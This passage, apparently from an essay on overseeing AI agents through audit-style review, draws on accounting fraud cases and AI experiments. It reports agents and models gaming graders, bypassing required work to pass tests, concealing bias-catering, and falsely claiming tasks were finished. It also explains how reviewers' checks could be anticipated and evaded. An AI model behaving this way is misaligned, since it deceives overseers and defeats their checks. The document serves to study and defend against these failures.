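A reviewer can also question an agent as often as necessary and put the same question to separate copies of a session, much as investigators interview witnesses separately, but suggestive wording may influence the answers. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and required them to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One tool was described as resetting the model's internal state, but it did nothing to the task. After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although no run succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had less effect. Ratings of strain aren't claims about invoices, but the result is a reason not to count ten answers to a leading question as ten pieces of evidence.

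The reviewer can also have a program test every item that doesn't need human judgment.

### When evidence becomes the target

HealthSouth's accounting staff adapted to their auditors. The SEC said they designed the false entries to avoid detection, according to Accounting Today. They inflated earnings by reducing an account for the estimated difference between what the company billed for patients and what insurers would pay. Because the amounts were estimates, auditors had few documents to check. The SEC's *Kenneth K. Livesay, Angela C. Ayers, Kay Morgan, Cathy C. Edwards* also describes a charge against one employee for giving the auditors a falsified invoice.

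Auditors therefore try not to become predictable. PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires them to include "an element of unpredictability" in their choice of procedures from year to year. They might test an account normally too small to attract attention, or visit a site unannounced.

An agent can adapt to its reviewer without planning to deceive. Developers train models partly by rewarding results that a grader accepts. If the grader judges a job by the agent's evidence, training reinforces whatever gets accepted, which may be good work or just evidence that makes the work look good. A company can create the same pressure without any training if it keeps the agents and instructions whose reports pass most often.

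The invented figures below show how the pass rate could mislead a reviewer. Suppose training makes the agent finish more jobs and makes the evidence for its unfinished jobs much more convincing.

| Out of 100 jobs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 70 | 80 |
| Finished jobs that pass review | 66.5 (95%) | 79.2 (99%) |
| Unfinished jobs that pass review | 3 (10%) | 16 (80%) |
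| All jobs that pass review | 69.5 | 95.2 |
| Share of passing jobs that are unfinished | 4.3% | 16.8% |

The reviewer sees the pass rate rise from about 70% to 95% and may decide to check less. The agent has improved, but the likelihood ratio of a pass has fallen from 9.5 to about 1.2, so a passing job is four times as likely to be unfinished as before.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support parts of this argument. Anthropic reports that a version of Claude had learned to cater to the biases of the models grading it and was reluctant to admit this when asked directly, though researchers found signs of the goal inside the model. Young cites an experiment in which training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Ma and colleagues found that coding agents often bypassed the library they were supposed to build once they could run the researchers'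 tests. None of these experiments rewarded an agent for getting its evidence past a reviewer, so nobody knows how large the effect would be in ordinary delegated work.

The effect should weaken some kinds of evidence more than others. Training can change anything the agent writes, including its log, its check script and its explanations, but not a supplier's own records. An agent whose work is checked against those records therefore has to get the invoices right. However, if the check covers only part of the job, the agent may learn to do only that part well.

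What the training rewards also matters. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that a model's explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful to how it decides. It proposes a method that uses counterfactuals, altered versions of a question that show what the answer depended on. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to explain itself, its explanations matched its changed behavior better than the fixed training examples did. So training on self-reports doesn't always make them less accurate.

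To be unpredictable, a reviewer has to vary the kind of check as well as the items checked. An agent whose training included thousands of random price checks won't be surprised by a random draw of 99 invoices. The reviewer could hold some checks in reserve, such as writing to a supplier or searching for postings the agent didn't report, and use one of them on a random tenth of the jobs that pass. With the figures in the table, a reserve check that recognizes every unfinished job has an 84% chance of finding at least one among ten passing jobs (1 − 0.832¹⁰). The results must stay out of the agent's training, or the reserve checks will become predictable too.

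### Error, fraud and the wrong analogy

Auditors prefer outside evidence partly because managers may be dishonest, but many false reports by agents look more like mistakes. For example, a script stops early and the agent doesn't mention it in its summary, or an agent logs itself out and treats the login link as proof of success.

*CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. Only 44.9% of the weaker agent's claims to have finished a task were correct, but it also declared failure 142 times, which a deceptive agent would be unlikely to do. The stronger agent was right 80.7% of the time and never declared failure. Its false claims could also be mistakes, but we can't tell from these figures.

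If most false reports are mistakes, a reviewer might learn more from engineers who work with unreliable instruments than from auditors. Engineers would measure how often the agent is wrong, find the conditions that cause the errors and fix them. This can work well. In one case, adding a sentence to a prompt cut dishonest answers after tool failures by about a factor of ten, an improvement few auditors could get by asking managers to be honest.

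The agent may also be more like a new clerk than a company's management, because the reviewer chooses its task and permissions. The reviewer would then be like the manager responsible for the clerk's work. Unlike an auditor, a manager can change the company's controls. On this view, testing results at the end is a poor substitute for limiting what the clerk can do.

These objections are largely right about why false reports happen, but they do little to undermine the ranking of evidence, because auditors look for material misstatements from error as well as fraud. A supplier's own statement helps against both a forger and a careless agent, since it comes from neither the forger nor the agent's bad scan.

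The cause of a false report affects how far apart the items in the ranking are. If an agent makes only honest mistakes, its log is quite useful, because it may contain the error message that the final report left out. If the agent is hiding something, the log loses most of its value, and so do the supplier statements the agent saved. A reviewer who assumed that every false report was an honest mistake would do badly against an agent that fabricates documents.

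The reviewer often can't tell which kind of failure has occurred. Brömme lists misconfiguration, hallucination and defective tools alongside malicious objectives as reasons agents may suppress events or manipulate records. Training on evidence makes this even harder to tell, because it can produce concealment that nobody intended.

A reviewer oversees an agent much as a manager oversees a clerk, and often has to both design the agent's controls and audit them, which an auditor may not do for a client. The reviewer can therefore reduce the risk of error directly, by removing permissions or rewriting instructions, but then has to judge whether those controls worked.
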